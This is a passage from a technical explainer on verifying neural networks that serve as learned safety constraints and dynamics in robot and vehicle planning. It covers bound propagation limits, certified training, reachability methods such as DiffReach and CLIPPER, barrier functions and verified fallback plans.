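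A joint constraint on several quantities can close the gap here. Since neither input exceeds 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, so x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that relaxing whole groups of neurons together does not remove the barrier in general.

Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and begins with two neurons:

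u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The output is f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where each absolute value is again a sum of two ReLUs. Suppose f is a vehicle's predicted distance from a person in metres, and the constraint is f ≥ 0.5.

The true minimum is 1. If u₁ or u₂ is 0, one of the absolute values is already 1. If both are positive, they add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 2 − 1 = 1.

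A layer-by-layer relaxation replaces the possible values of (u₁, u₂) with a convex set. The network produces (2, 0) from the input (−1, −1) and (0, 2) from (−1, 1). Any convex set containing both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f is 0. No input produces this midpoint, just as neither safe route in the earlier aisle example passes through the centre of the pillar. But the next layer's constraints only relate that layer to the values it receives, and they must allow every value in the convex set, including (1, 1). The lower bound is therefore at most 0, even if each layer's relaxation is as tight as possible.

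Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the bound at 0 or below, so the error can be arbitrarily large. Any sensible safety limit would scale with the output, but the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true range. For example, suppose x is in [−1, 1], u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and the output is the smaller of u₁ and u₁ + u₂ − 1. The output is 0 for every x. The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (1, 0) or (0, 2), so a layer-by-layer relaxation also allows their midpoint, (0.5, 1), where the output would be 0.5. The relaxation therefore gives a constant function a range at least 0.5 wide.

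Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the barrier either. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass values on unchanged, so that no group of layers relaxed together is long enough to connect the two informative parts of the network. For any fixed fraction below 100%, relaxing that fraction of the layers at a time fails on some network. Relaxing all layers together is exact, but computing that relaxation means solving the original verification problem. The result also holds for sigmoid networks. Mao and colleagues call it the universal convex barrier and have formalised their proofs in Lean.

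However, a checker that works backwards from an assumed violation can prove the constraint in the main example. If f is below 0.5, each absolute value is below 0.5, so u₁ and u₂ are both above 0.5. Both neurons are then active, so u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. But two values above 0.5 must sum to more than 1, which is a contradiction. The theorem doesn't rule out this inference because it concerns a relaxation built once from the original input box, whereas the backward pass narrows the ranges and then builds a tighter relaxation. Backward tightening still isn't a general solution, because it fails on the 14-neuron network.

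### Adding neurons or dividing the inputs

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the bounds exact. One is to add neurons that don't change the network's output. In the example, f always lies between 1 and 2, so it equals

1 + ReLU(f − 1) − ReLU(f − 2).

A relaxation that treats the two new neurons together can use the fact that both depend on f. The first exceeds the second by at least 0 and at most 1, so the computed range is exactly [1, 2], no matter how loose the earlier bounds on f.

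The same construction works for every ReLU network, but it requires the exact minimum and maximum, which the checker was trying to find. If the guess were wrong, the new neurons would change the output, and the proof would be about a different network. A company could use the changed network anyway, which makes sense for a controller whose steering angle has to stay within limits. But if a company limits the output of a collision predictor to 1%, it can prove that the predicted risk never exceeds 1%, but the predictor can no longer warn of a collision.

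Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, which its designers use to create difficult test problems. It produces a network with the same outputs but more unstable neurons, so a checker may fail on one version of a network and succeed on another.

The other remedy is to split the inputs into pieces. The layer-by-layer bounds are exact if the inputs in each piece produce a convex set of values after every layer. For the lower bound in the example, three cases are enough: u₁ is 0, u₂ is 0, or both neurons are active. The bound is 1 in each case.

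The number of cases needed for an exact bound depends on the relaxation. To find the largest of d inputs, a network can compare the first two, then compare the result with the third, and so on. Mao and colleagues show that bounding this network exactly with a single-neuron relaxation takes 2^(d − 1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. A multi-neuron relaxation needs no splitting, and its number of constraints is proportional to d. They also prove that, in the worst case, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more cases than a single-neuron one, though each case can take much longer to compute.

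### The argument against propagation for learned constraints

These results suggest an argument that propagation should not be the check for learned constraints:

1. With any fixed relaxation, some true properties have no proof.
2. Trained networks have such properties.
3. Splitting can supply the missing proofs, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many cases.
4. So a checker without splitting will leave safe plans undecided, and a checker with splitting may not finish in time.

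The theorems establish the claim about fixed relaxations, but they concern networks chosen to defeat a method. An operator who refuses all undecided plans also refuses any unsafe plans among them. In practice, the number of safe plans lost this way depends on the network and on how much margin the plans have.

Bound propagation fails to prove some true properties of trained networks. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, left more than half of the true properties of the ACAS Xu networks unproved. But the builders of those networks didn't train them to be easy to verify, and a company that trains its own constraint can train it to be.

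### Training networks to be provable

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a network's error on examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the output for a box around each example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. One such method, MTL-IBP, combines the worst error under interval bounds with the error on difficult inputs found by an attack.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. For each of 10,000 test images, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to prove that the network would still classify the image correctly if every pixel value changed by a small amount. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photos, and TinyImageNet has 200.

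| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Proved | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

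Training for provability works to some extent, since the verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. But the verifier used splitting, so propagation alone would have proved fewer. Most of the failures were due to the networks rather than the verifier. For the standard network in the first row, 17.5% of the images were classified correctly but not proved. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6%, so the remaining 11% or so probably had a permitted change that makes the network misclassify them.

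Making networks provable lowers their accuracy. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 95%. The provable networks are at least 9 percentage points less accurate for the smaller change and at least 37 for the larger one, although some of this difference may come from their size and design. Mao and colleagues cite a finding that interval bounds are tight only if training strongly restricts the signs of the weights, which helps explain the lower accuracy. They suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but at the time researchers had used these only for verification.

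Lower accuracy in a learned safety constraint is itself a safety problem. If a collision predictor is easy to verify but often wrong, many of the proofs will be about wrong predictions. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for a predictor with a few inputs, such as speed, distance and floor condition, than for an image classifier with thousands, but the competition results don't test this. A company would have to train its predictor both with and without the aim of making it easy to verify, then compare the two versions' errors on real cases, especially dangerous situations that each version classifies as safe.

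### Splitting in practice

Verifiers have improved greatly on standard problems despite exponential growth in the worst case. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, checking a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, including 47 with counterexamples, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools also settled all 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables.

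Ladner and colleagues also report results on harder sets. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems. It settled 38 of 60 problems from the six provable classifiers above, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. The organiser of this set had deliberately included many difficult problems, and α,β-CROWN had already failed on 18 of the 60 with a 1,000-second limit. These results are weak evidence about the average case, but they show that certified training doesn't remove the need for splitting.

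Nobody can promise a verdict on every network within a fixed time, but this is a weaker argument against a checker for one small network that its operator knows in advance. The operator can run the checker on thousands of typical plans, measure how many remain undecided, and retrain the network or widen the margins if too many do. The operator can also do the splitting before deployment, just as a warehouse operator can prove bounds in advance for a day's conditions.

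Tools that split are complicated programs, and the competition recorded incorrect results for some of them: 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply one. The totals don't separate false counterexamples, which only cause the operator to reject a safe plan, from false proofs, which could let an unsafe plan through. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to produce checkable proofs.

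The rules for judging counterexamples also had to change. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, only a counterexample that met the constraints exactly could overturn another tool's proof. Results very close to a limit can still depend on rounding when the network runs, which is another reason to leave a margin.

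### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

Understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. For the network that finds the largest of 20 inputs, single-neuron bounds need 524,288 cases. Someone who knows what the network computes can prove in 19 short steps that the output is at most 1. At each comparison, the current largest value y and the next input x are both at most 1, so ReLU(y − x) is at most 1 − x. The new largest value, x + ReLU(y − x), is therefore also at most 1.

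Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. The team trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network's algorithm, and a more faithful account of that algorithm gave tighter bounds.

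An explanation of a trained network is only approximate, so a proof that relies on it has to bound whatever the explanation leaves out. These remainders have no structure that the proof can use, and their bounds add up from one step to the next, as in ordinary bound propagation. A bound on accuracy is also too weak for a hard constraint. A network can be right on 99% of inputs and still break the constraint on the rest, so a checker would need the same kind of proof for every input in the plan's box.

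## Plans of many steps under learned dynamics

The outcome of each step in a plan is the starting point of the next. If nobody can write down formulas for how a system moves, a company can fit a network to recordings of its motion. This network, called the learned dynamics, takes the current state x and the action u and predicts the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

For a warehouse vehicle, the state might be its position, heading and speed. To check a ten-step plan, the checker has to carry bounds through ten copies of the network. The proof covers the predicted motion, which may differ from the real motion.

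### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in after t steps. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so the checker computes over-approximations. It starts with a box containing every possible starting state, for instance the measured position plus or minus the sensor error. It then finds a set that contains every state the first action can lead to, uses that set as the input for the second step, and so on. No step loses a possible state, as in a chain of interval operations, so every set is a valid over-approximation. The plan is safe if none of these sets contains a forbidden state.

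Some plans must also reach a goal. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires every possible run to reach the goal, though not necessarily at the same step. Its checker proves this by finding one step at which the whole over-approximation of the reachable set lies inside the goal. If fast runs pass through the goal before slow ones arrive, there may be no such step, and then the result is undecided even with exact reachable sets.

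### The wrapping effect

Suppose each step of a plan rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees, and the checker stores every reachable set as an axis-aligned box. The square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] becomes a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest box around the diamond is [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], which is √2 times as wide as the original square. At the next step, the checker rotates this larger box, including the corners that no state can reach, and puts another box around the result.

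After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area. The true set stays the same size throughout, and because ten turns of 45 degrees add up to a turn and a quarter, it ends up coinciding with the original square.

This is called the wrapping effect. It differs from the dependency problem because each box is the smallest one that contains the turned box before it, so the checker makes no avoidable error within any single step. The bounds loosen because the checker keeps only a box between steps.

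Splitting a turn into smaller steps can widen the bounds further. Each turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies their width by cos θ + sin θ. A quarter turn in one step leaves the width unchanged, two steps of 45 degrees double it, and ninety steps of one degree multiply it by about 4.7.

Other errors compound too. Suppose each step multiplies the width of a range by L, and the relaxation of the network adds a further e. If the first range has width w, the width after T steps is

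Lᵀw + e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose each step adds a relaxation error of e = 1 mm and multiplies the error from earlier steps by L. With L = 1.1, the total error after 50 steps is 1.16 m, compared with 5 cm if earlier errors did not grow. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 1 cm. A long plan is therefore much easier to check if each step brings neighbouring states closer together.

### Fixed actions and feedback

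A plan can fix its actions in advance or use a controller, which chooses each action after measuring the current state. The controller can also be a neural network. Feedback often brings states closer together, but the checker's bounds have to capture this effect.

Let x be a vehicle's sideways distance in metres from its planned path. x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and bumps in the floor shift the vehicle sideways by up to 0.1 m per step. If the plan fixes the steering in advance, these shifts can add up, and after ten steps x lies in [−1.5, 1.5].

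Now suppose a controller corrects half the distance at each step, so u = −0.5x. The next distance is x + u plus the bump, or 0.5x plus the bump. After ten steps, the distance from the path is at most about 0.2 m.

A checker that bounds the controller and the vehicle separately misses this improvement. It computes that u lies in [−0.25, 0.25], then adds this range to [−0.5, 0.5] as if the two were unrelated. It therefore treats the correction as another disturbance, and each step multiplies the range by 1.5 instead of 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about [−40, 40]. This is the dependency problem repeated at every step, and the checker can avoid it only by tracking how u depends on x.

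### Sets that remember where they came from

A zonotope is a set with a centre c and several vectors gᵢ, called generators. It contains every point

c + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ,

where each zᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The square in the rotation example has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn it, the checker turns the centre and both generators, and the result is exact. After ten steps, it has the original square and not a box 32 times as wide. The same works for any linear step.

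Each new disturbance adds generators. If a bump can move the vehicle in two directions at each step, a two-dimensional zonotope that starts with two generators has 202 after 100 steps. Programs usually limit the number by replacing several small generators with a box, which brings back some wrapping. For a nonlinear step, the checker can use a linear approximation and add a box that covers the approximation error.

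Zonotopes are convex, so they can't fit a curved set like an arc tightly. Suppose a vehicle drives 10 m in a straight line, but its heading is uncertain by up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) either way. Its possible end positions form an arc, and any zonotope that contains the arc also contains the midpoint between the arc's ends, which is 45 cm from the nearest point the vehicle can reach.

A Taylor model represents a set by a polynomial plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. For a heading θ, the end position is

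(10 − 5θ², 10θ) plus an error of at most 0.4 cm forwards and 4.5 cm sideways.

In a Taylor model, the polynomial follows the curve, so a box only has to bound the small error terms. Taylor models can also cover the time between steps, when motion follows a differential equation. The checker chooses a candidate polynomial and error interval, substitutes both into the equation, and tests whether the resulting error lies inside the candidate interval. If it does, the polynomial plus that interval contains the true motion.

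For example, suppose the speed x of a coasting vehicle follows ẋ = −x, starting from a value x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. The checker starts with the guess that for the first 0.1 s, x = x₀(1 − τ) with an error in [−0.01, 0.01], where τ is the time. By the equation, x equals x₀ minus the integral of x from 0 to τ. Substituting the guess into this integral gives a new error, equal to x₀τ²/2 minus the integral of the old error. The new error lies in [−0.001, 0.0065], which is inside the guessed interval, so the guess is proved. Repeating the calculation with the new interval can tighten it.

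The drawback is that the number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the number of state variables. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) limit the polynomial to linear terms and, for continuous motion, products of time and a state variable. For n state variables, the number of coefficients is then proportional to n², compared with n³ if all quadratic terms are kept. The restricted polynomial loses most of its ability to follow curves, but a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

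### Bounding the whole plan at once

The checker can also treat the plan as a single deep network. Ten steps of a three-layer network make a thirty-layer network, and linear bound propagation (CROWN) can substitute backward from the last step to the starting state. In the feedback example, it writes x + u as x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the correction cancels half of the error. In the rotation example, every step is linear, so the bounds after ten steps are exact.

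Full CROWN takes time proportional to the square of the number of layers, so checking 50 steps jointly takes about 2,500 times as long as checking one, while checking them separately takes only 50 times as long.

Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, is a compromise. It bounds one step at a time but writes every result in terms of the starting state:

c + Az + I,

where z is the position within the starting box, A is a matrix, and I is an interval for the error. In the next step, DiffReach places this expression in front of the network and applies CROWN to the combination. Terms in z can still cancel across steps, and only the errors in I lose their connection with earlier ones.

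To keep this form, the upper and lower lines for each neuron must have the same slope. For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 1], DiffReach could use z/2 as the lower line and z/2 + 1/2 as the upper line. Because the slopes must match, the checker loses the freedom α-CROWN has to choose the slope of the lower line.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with joint CROWN on 128 starting boxes and ten steps. The joint bounds were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. The network had three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights, so the comparison doesn't show how large the difference would be for trained dynamics.

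For a controller, DiffReach bounds the controller's output at each step as a linear expression in z, then uses a Taylor model to follow the motion while the vehicle holds that action. Earlier programs that combined these two methods typically passed only intervals between them, which causes the problem with u and x described above. The program immrax uses intervals for continuous motion as well. On a four-rotor drone, up to 95% of immrax's results were infinite because the ranges overflowed. Dividing each starting box into 64 parts still left the sets much too large.

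### Training a controller for a longer proof

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik trained controllers so that a verifier could prove their first K steps safe. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results, such as reaching a goal quickly, and they added a penalty based on the computed bounds. The verifier had exact access to the learned dynamics.

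Training begins with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. A controller that becomes safe at step 20 may no longer be provably safe at step 5, so the program stores starting states that broke or nearly broke the constraint at any earlier stage and keeps training on them. Each training update changes the network only slightly, so the verifier can reuse parts of its previous calculation.

Wu and colleagues often couldn't prove a single controller safe for every starting state, so they kept it for the states where the proof succeeded and trained another for the rest. This is a form of splitting, with a different controller for each case. At run time, the system only needs to look up the controller for its starting state.

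The method was tested on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. In one example, a drone had to pass a series of obstacles and be proved safe for the first 50 steps. The method verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of the five earlier methods it was compared with. In tests, the controllers also stayed safe far beyond the verified horizon, but their safety there was not proved.

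DiffReach can train both the dynamics and the controller in a similar way, by adding a penalty for the total width of the reachable sets to the usual prediction or tracking error. Shen and Chou found that this made the sets much smaller and the predictions only slightly worse. Here too, training starts with short horizons, because the sets would otherwise become so large that the penalty gives no useful direction. Training the dynamics this way carries a risk, because the sets can also shrink if the model understates how much small differences matter. The prediction error discourages this, but only for motions in the training data.

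### Run times and the need for splitting

DiffReach can be fast enough to run while a robot moves. Shen and Chou used it to bound the motion of six quadrotors, joined by simulated springs, over 100 steps of 0.02 s. The system had 72 state variables, and the calculation took 0.20 s on a graphics processor, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 random starting states. Random samples can miss the extremes, so the computed ranges are on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

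Bounds for a robot arm with ten joints were looser, and splitting only partly corrected this. The table gives the range of positions that the end of the arm could reach after 100 steps of 0.01 s.

| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 samples | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| DiffReach without splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| DiffReach with 64 parts | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
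| DiffReach with 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

In a separate test, splitting the input into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the computation time from 2 to 5 milliseconds. Without splitting, twenty steps of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

Bounds loosen more over longer horizons with continuous-time feedback than with fixed actions. When the horizon became five times as long, the median volume of the bounds rose from 1.32 to 1.89 times the sampled volume for a quadrotor with learned dynamics and planned actions, and from 1.86 to 18.6 times for a continuous-time controller. These medians exclude runs whose bounds became infinite, which happened in 42% of the controller's runs. Splitting the quadrotor's three orientation angles into eight parts in total lowered that share to 24% and the ratio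 at the longest horizon to 6.2.

DiffReach often gives usable bounds without splitting, but it relies heavily on splitting for long runs with feedback. Shen and Chou measured the size of the sets and the success of the resulting plans. Neither measure gives the share of plans that a checker would prove safe, because that share also depends on how close each plan comes to a forbidden state.

### CLIPPER

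The verifier CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, relies on splitting by design. In their tests, only the controller is a network, while ordinary formulas describe the motion:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + Bu(xₜ) + ε).

Here δ is the length of a step, F describes how the system moves by itself, B determines which quantities the controller changes, and ε is a disturbance. CLIPPER joins the formulas and the copies of the controller into one graph, so it can propagate linear bounds through the whole plan.

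For each nonlinear formula, CLIPPER starts with upper and lower values on a grid and connects them with straight pieces. It then replaces these pieces with one plane above and one below. Each plane can have any slope, because CLIPPER shifts the upper plane until it is at or above all the upper values and the lower plane until it is at or below all the lower values. For x² on [0, 1] with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the upper values are 0, 0.25 and 1. The lowest line with slope 1 that is at or above all three is y = x. As with α-CROWN, CLIPPER can adjust the slope to improve the final bound.

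CLIPPER first computes a box for each step. If the boxes fail to prove the constraint, it calculates tighter bounds over the whole plan, which keep the connections between steps. It can then split the starting box, a neuron or the state at a later step. Splitting a later state narrows every calculation that follows from it. When Akinwande and colleagues allowed 96 parts, splitting later states as well as the starting box made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting box alone, but took 15% to 25% longer.

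CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, and ten were reported as solved. It proved six of the eight requirements that were true. The other four solved problems had false requirements, and solving them meant only computing the reachable sets. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the closest competitor, which uses zonotopes.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Time covered (s) | CLIPPER (s) | CORA (s) |
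|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeping distance behind a car | 6 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| stabilising a cart | 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 | 3.5 | no proof |
| parking a simple car model | 4 | 50 | 10 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 6 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 6 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| stabilising a quadrotor's height | 12 | 50 | 5 | no proof | no proof |
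| docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 | 40 | no proof | no proof |

CORA was faster on the car and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect. Changes of heading rotate the reachable set, and CORA's zonotopes can rotate with it. CLIPPER reports each set as a box and makes up for the lost precision by splitting more. These three problems clearly depended on splitting, but how many of the six proofs would have succeeded without it cannot be determined from the published times. Two other programs, which encode the whole plan as a mixed-integer problem, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the car problem.

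The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one had adversarial training, which exposes a network to difficult inputs. CLIPPER verified that controller in an eighth of the time it needed for the other. So training for robustness can make a long plan easier to verify, as it does for a single network.

The failure on the spacecraft is more likely due to its large starting box than to its number of state variables, since it has only four and moves according to linear formulas. The spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 m wide, while the car's starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction. A plan checked shortly before it runs usually has a small starting box, because sensors have just measured the state.

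These proofs apply only at the chosen time steps. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in a 0.2 s step, so it could cut the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions. To rule this out, the checker can enlarge the obstacle or use a method such as Taylor models, which also bounds the motion between steps.

### Finding plans with the same bounds

Shen and Chou's planner uses reachable sets while it searches. It generates many possible action sequences, computes the reachable sets for each, and chooses the sequence with the lowest total of task cost and safety penalty. On a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object around a forbidden area, the planner produced about ten new plans per second. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that ignored uncertainty.

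However, the planner still returns the plan with the lowest total even if every candidate comes too close to the forbidden area, because the penalty is not a hard constraint. A separate checker must therefore test the chosen plan's reachable sets before the robot carries out the plan.

BaB-ND, which Keyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead treats the actions as unknowns and searches for the best sequence by splitting the range of possible actions into parts. For each part, it estimates the lowest cost that any sequence could achieve. If it already has a plan with a cost of 10 and the estimate for some part is 12, it discards that part. BaB-ND uses the same kind of bounds as the verifier α,β-CROWN, but to find a good plan under learned dynamics rather than to prove a plan safe. A wrong bound might make BaB-ND miss a better plan, whereas in a safety check it could let a violation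 through.

### Barrier functions

A proof that a plan is safe for 50 steps doesn't cover step 51. Barrier functions can prove that a system stays safe forever, using a condition on a single moment.

A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and is negative on every forbidden state. The aim is to show that a system that starts with B ≥ 0 can always keep B ≥ 0. For a system that moves in steps, this holds if every state with B ≥ 0 has an action that leads to another such state, because the next state then has such an action too.

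In continuous time, the condition limits how fast B may fall. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without control and g determines the effect of the action u. Then every state with B(x) ≥ 0 must have a permitted action u such that

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇B describes how B changes with each state variable, so the first term is the rate at which B changes over time. The function α is zero when B is zero and increases with B. For example, if α(B) = B, then B may fall at a rate of at most its current value per second, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

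Take the warehouse vehicle at a distance s from an obstacle, with speed v and brakes that slow it by at least 2 m/s². If we leave out its reaction time, a barrier function is

B = s − v²/4,

the distance that would remain after braking. Braking at 2 m/s² keeps B constant, so a suitable action always exists. The vehicle doesn't have to brake all the time, though. When it coasts, B falls at the rate v, which the condition permits as long as v ≤ B. At 2.2 m/s, the vehicle may therefore coast until the obstacle is 3.41 m away.

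The proof shows that a safe action exists, but the planner may not choose it. At run time, a filter can test the proposed action and, if it fails the condition, replace it with the closest one that passes. For a known state, the condition is linear in u, so finding the replacement is usually a small, quick calculation.

### When the barrier is a network

People can find a barrier function by hand for a braking vehicle, but this is hard for more complicated systems. A company can train a network as a candidate and then verify it. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this with bounds on three things:

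- the value of B, to prove that it is negative on all forbidden states and to find where it may be positive
- the gradient of B
- the dynamics f and g

Ordinary linear bound propagation can bound B, but bounding the gradient requires an extension. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, where each matrix is the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. These slopes depend on the input, so Vertovec and colleagues enclose each slope between two lines. They then multiply the matrices one at a time, starting from the last layer, and use McCormick planes to bound the products.

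The checker bounds the dynamics with a linear approximation around a point, plus a box that contains the approximation's error. If the dynamics are a neural network, linear bound propagation can also provide these bounds. The checker again needs McCormick planes to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics. For the control term, it only needs to find one action that works, so it can use either end of each action's range.

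A small example shows why large regions cause trouble. Let ẋ = −x, B(x) = 1 − x² and α(B) = B, with x in [−1, 1]. The condition is

(−2x)(−x) + 1 − x² ≥ 0.

The left side equals 1 + x², so the condition holds everywhere. But the interval rules put the gradient in [−2, 2] and the dynamics in [−1, 1], which allows their product to be as low as −2. Since B is at least 0, the computed lower bound on the left side is −2. Averaging the two lower McCormick planes, as Vertovec and colleagues do in their experiments, doesn't improve this bound. If the checker splits the range at zero, the gradient and the dynamics have the same sign in each half, so their product is never negative and the checker can prove the condition on both halves.

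Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split each undecided one along its longest edge. They can also use the opposite bounds to prove that a region violates the condition, which shows that the candidate is not a valid barrier. They compared their method on six problems with dReal, a solver based on the δ-complete procedures of Gao and colleagues. The last column gives dReal's result on the same networks.

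| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Seconds | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.7 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.8 | not applicable |

All six networks were valid on the whole state space. The method ran on an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory. But every proof needed more than a thousand regions, and one needed three million, so bound propagation without splitting would have proved none of the networks valid. Most of the regions lay where B or the left side of the condition was close to zero.

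This matters less than it would for a plan, because the company can verify the barrier once, before deployment, and the filter doesn't need to split anything at run time. The problems here were small, though. Balancing a pole on a cart, one of the hardest to describe, has only four state variables. Wu and colleagues chose proofs for a limited number of steps because they considered permanent safety extremely difficult to prove for all but the simplest dynamics.

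The two methods can also work together. If a plan's last reachable set lies entirely where B ≥ 0, the reachable sets prove the plan safe, and the barrier's filter can keep the system safe after the plan ends. The checker then needs to examine only the states near the plan.

### Acting on an undecided answer

A moving vehicle can't wait when its checker hasn't determined whether a plan is safe, because continuing to drive is also an action. It needs another plan that the checker has already proved safe.

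One solution is to make every plan end in a safe state, such as standing still in a free area. The vehicle starts with a verified plan of this kind. While it drives, the planner proposes a new plan, and the checker tests the first part of that plan together with a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe state. If the checker proves both safe in time, the vehicle switches to the new plan. If the checker finds a violation, cannot decide or runs out of time, the vehicle continues with the old plan and its fallback, so it always has a verified plan even if the checker repeatedly fails to verify new ones.

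Suppose the warehouse vehicle drives at 2 m/s and receives a new plan every 0.5 s. Each plan is to drive on for 0.5 s and then stop. The vehicle covers 1.0 m before the stop begins, 0.6 m during its 0.3 s reaction time, and up to 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 2.6 m of clear space ahead.

1. With 3.4 m of free floor ahead, the checker accepts the plan.
2. After 0.5 s, 2.4 m remain. The next plan would again need 2.6 m, so the checker doesn't accept it.
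3. The vehicle carries out the stop from the first plan, which needs at most 1.6 m.

The second plan might have been safe, for instance if the brakes were better than the worst case. The vehicle then stops unnecessarily, but it doesn't hit anything. Loose bounds only make these unnecessary stops more frequent.

The free floor must also allow for everything that people and other vehicles could do before the vehicle stops. Christian Pek and colleagues applied this to road traffic in 2020. Their checker computes where other road users could be if they follow the traffic rules, and it accepts a planned path only if the path and a fallback both avoid all these places. In tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. The checker guarantees that the car doesn't cause an accident, but another driver who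 breaks the rules can still hit it.

The choice of method depends on the time limit. A checker with less than 0.5 s could use DiffReach on the six quadrotors, which took 0.20 s, but not CLIPPER on the simple car, which took 79 s for ten seconds of driving. The checker can still use splitting if it stops at the deadline, but it has a proof only if it has settled every part by then. If any part is undecided, the vehicle keeps its old plan.

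Some systems have no simple safe state. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger. The fallback for these systems must lead to a state from which they can continue safely, such as a holding pattern or a region covered by a verified barrier function. Before the vehicle starts to move, the checker must prove that its first plan ends in such a state, because otherwise the scheme has nothing to fall back on.

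## From a verified model to a safe action

A checker proves a statement about formulas. An operator who concludes from it that a real action is safe relies on three premises:

1. The formula for the constraint expresses what people meant by it.
2. The model contains everything the world may do while the plan runs.
3. The computation is sound for the software and hardware in use.

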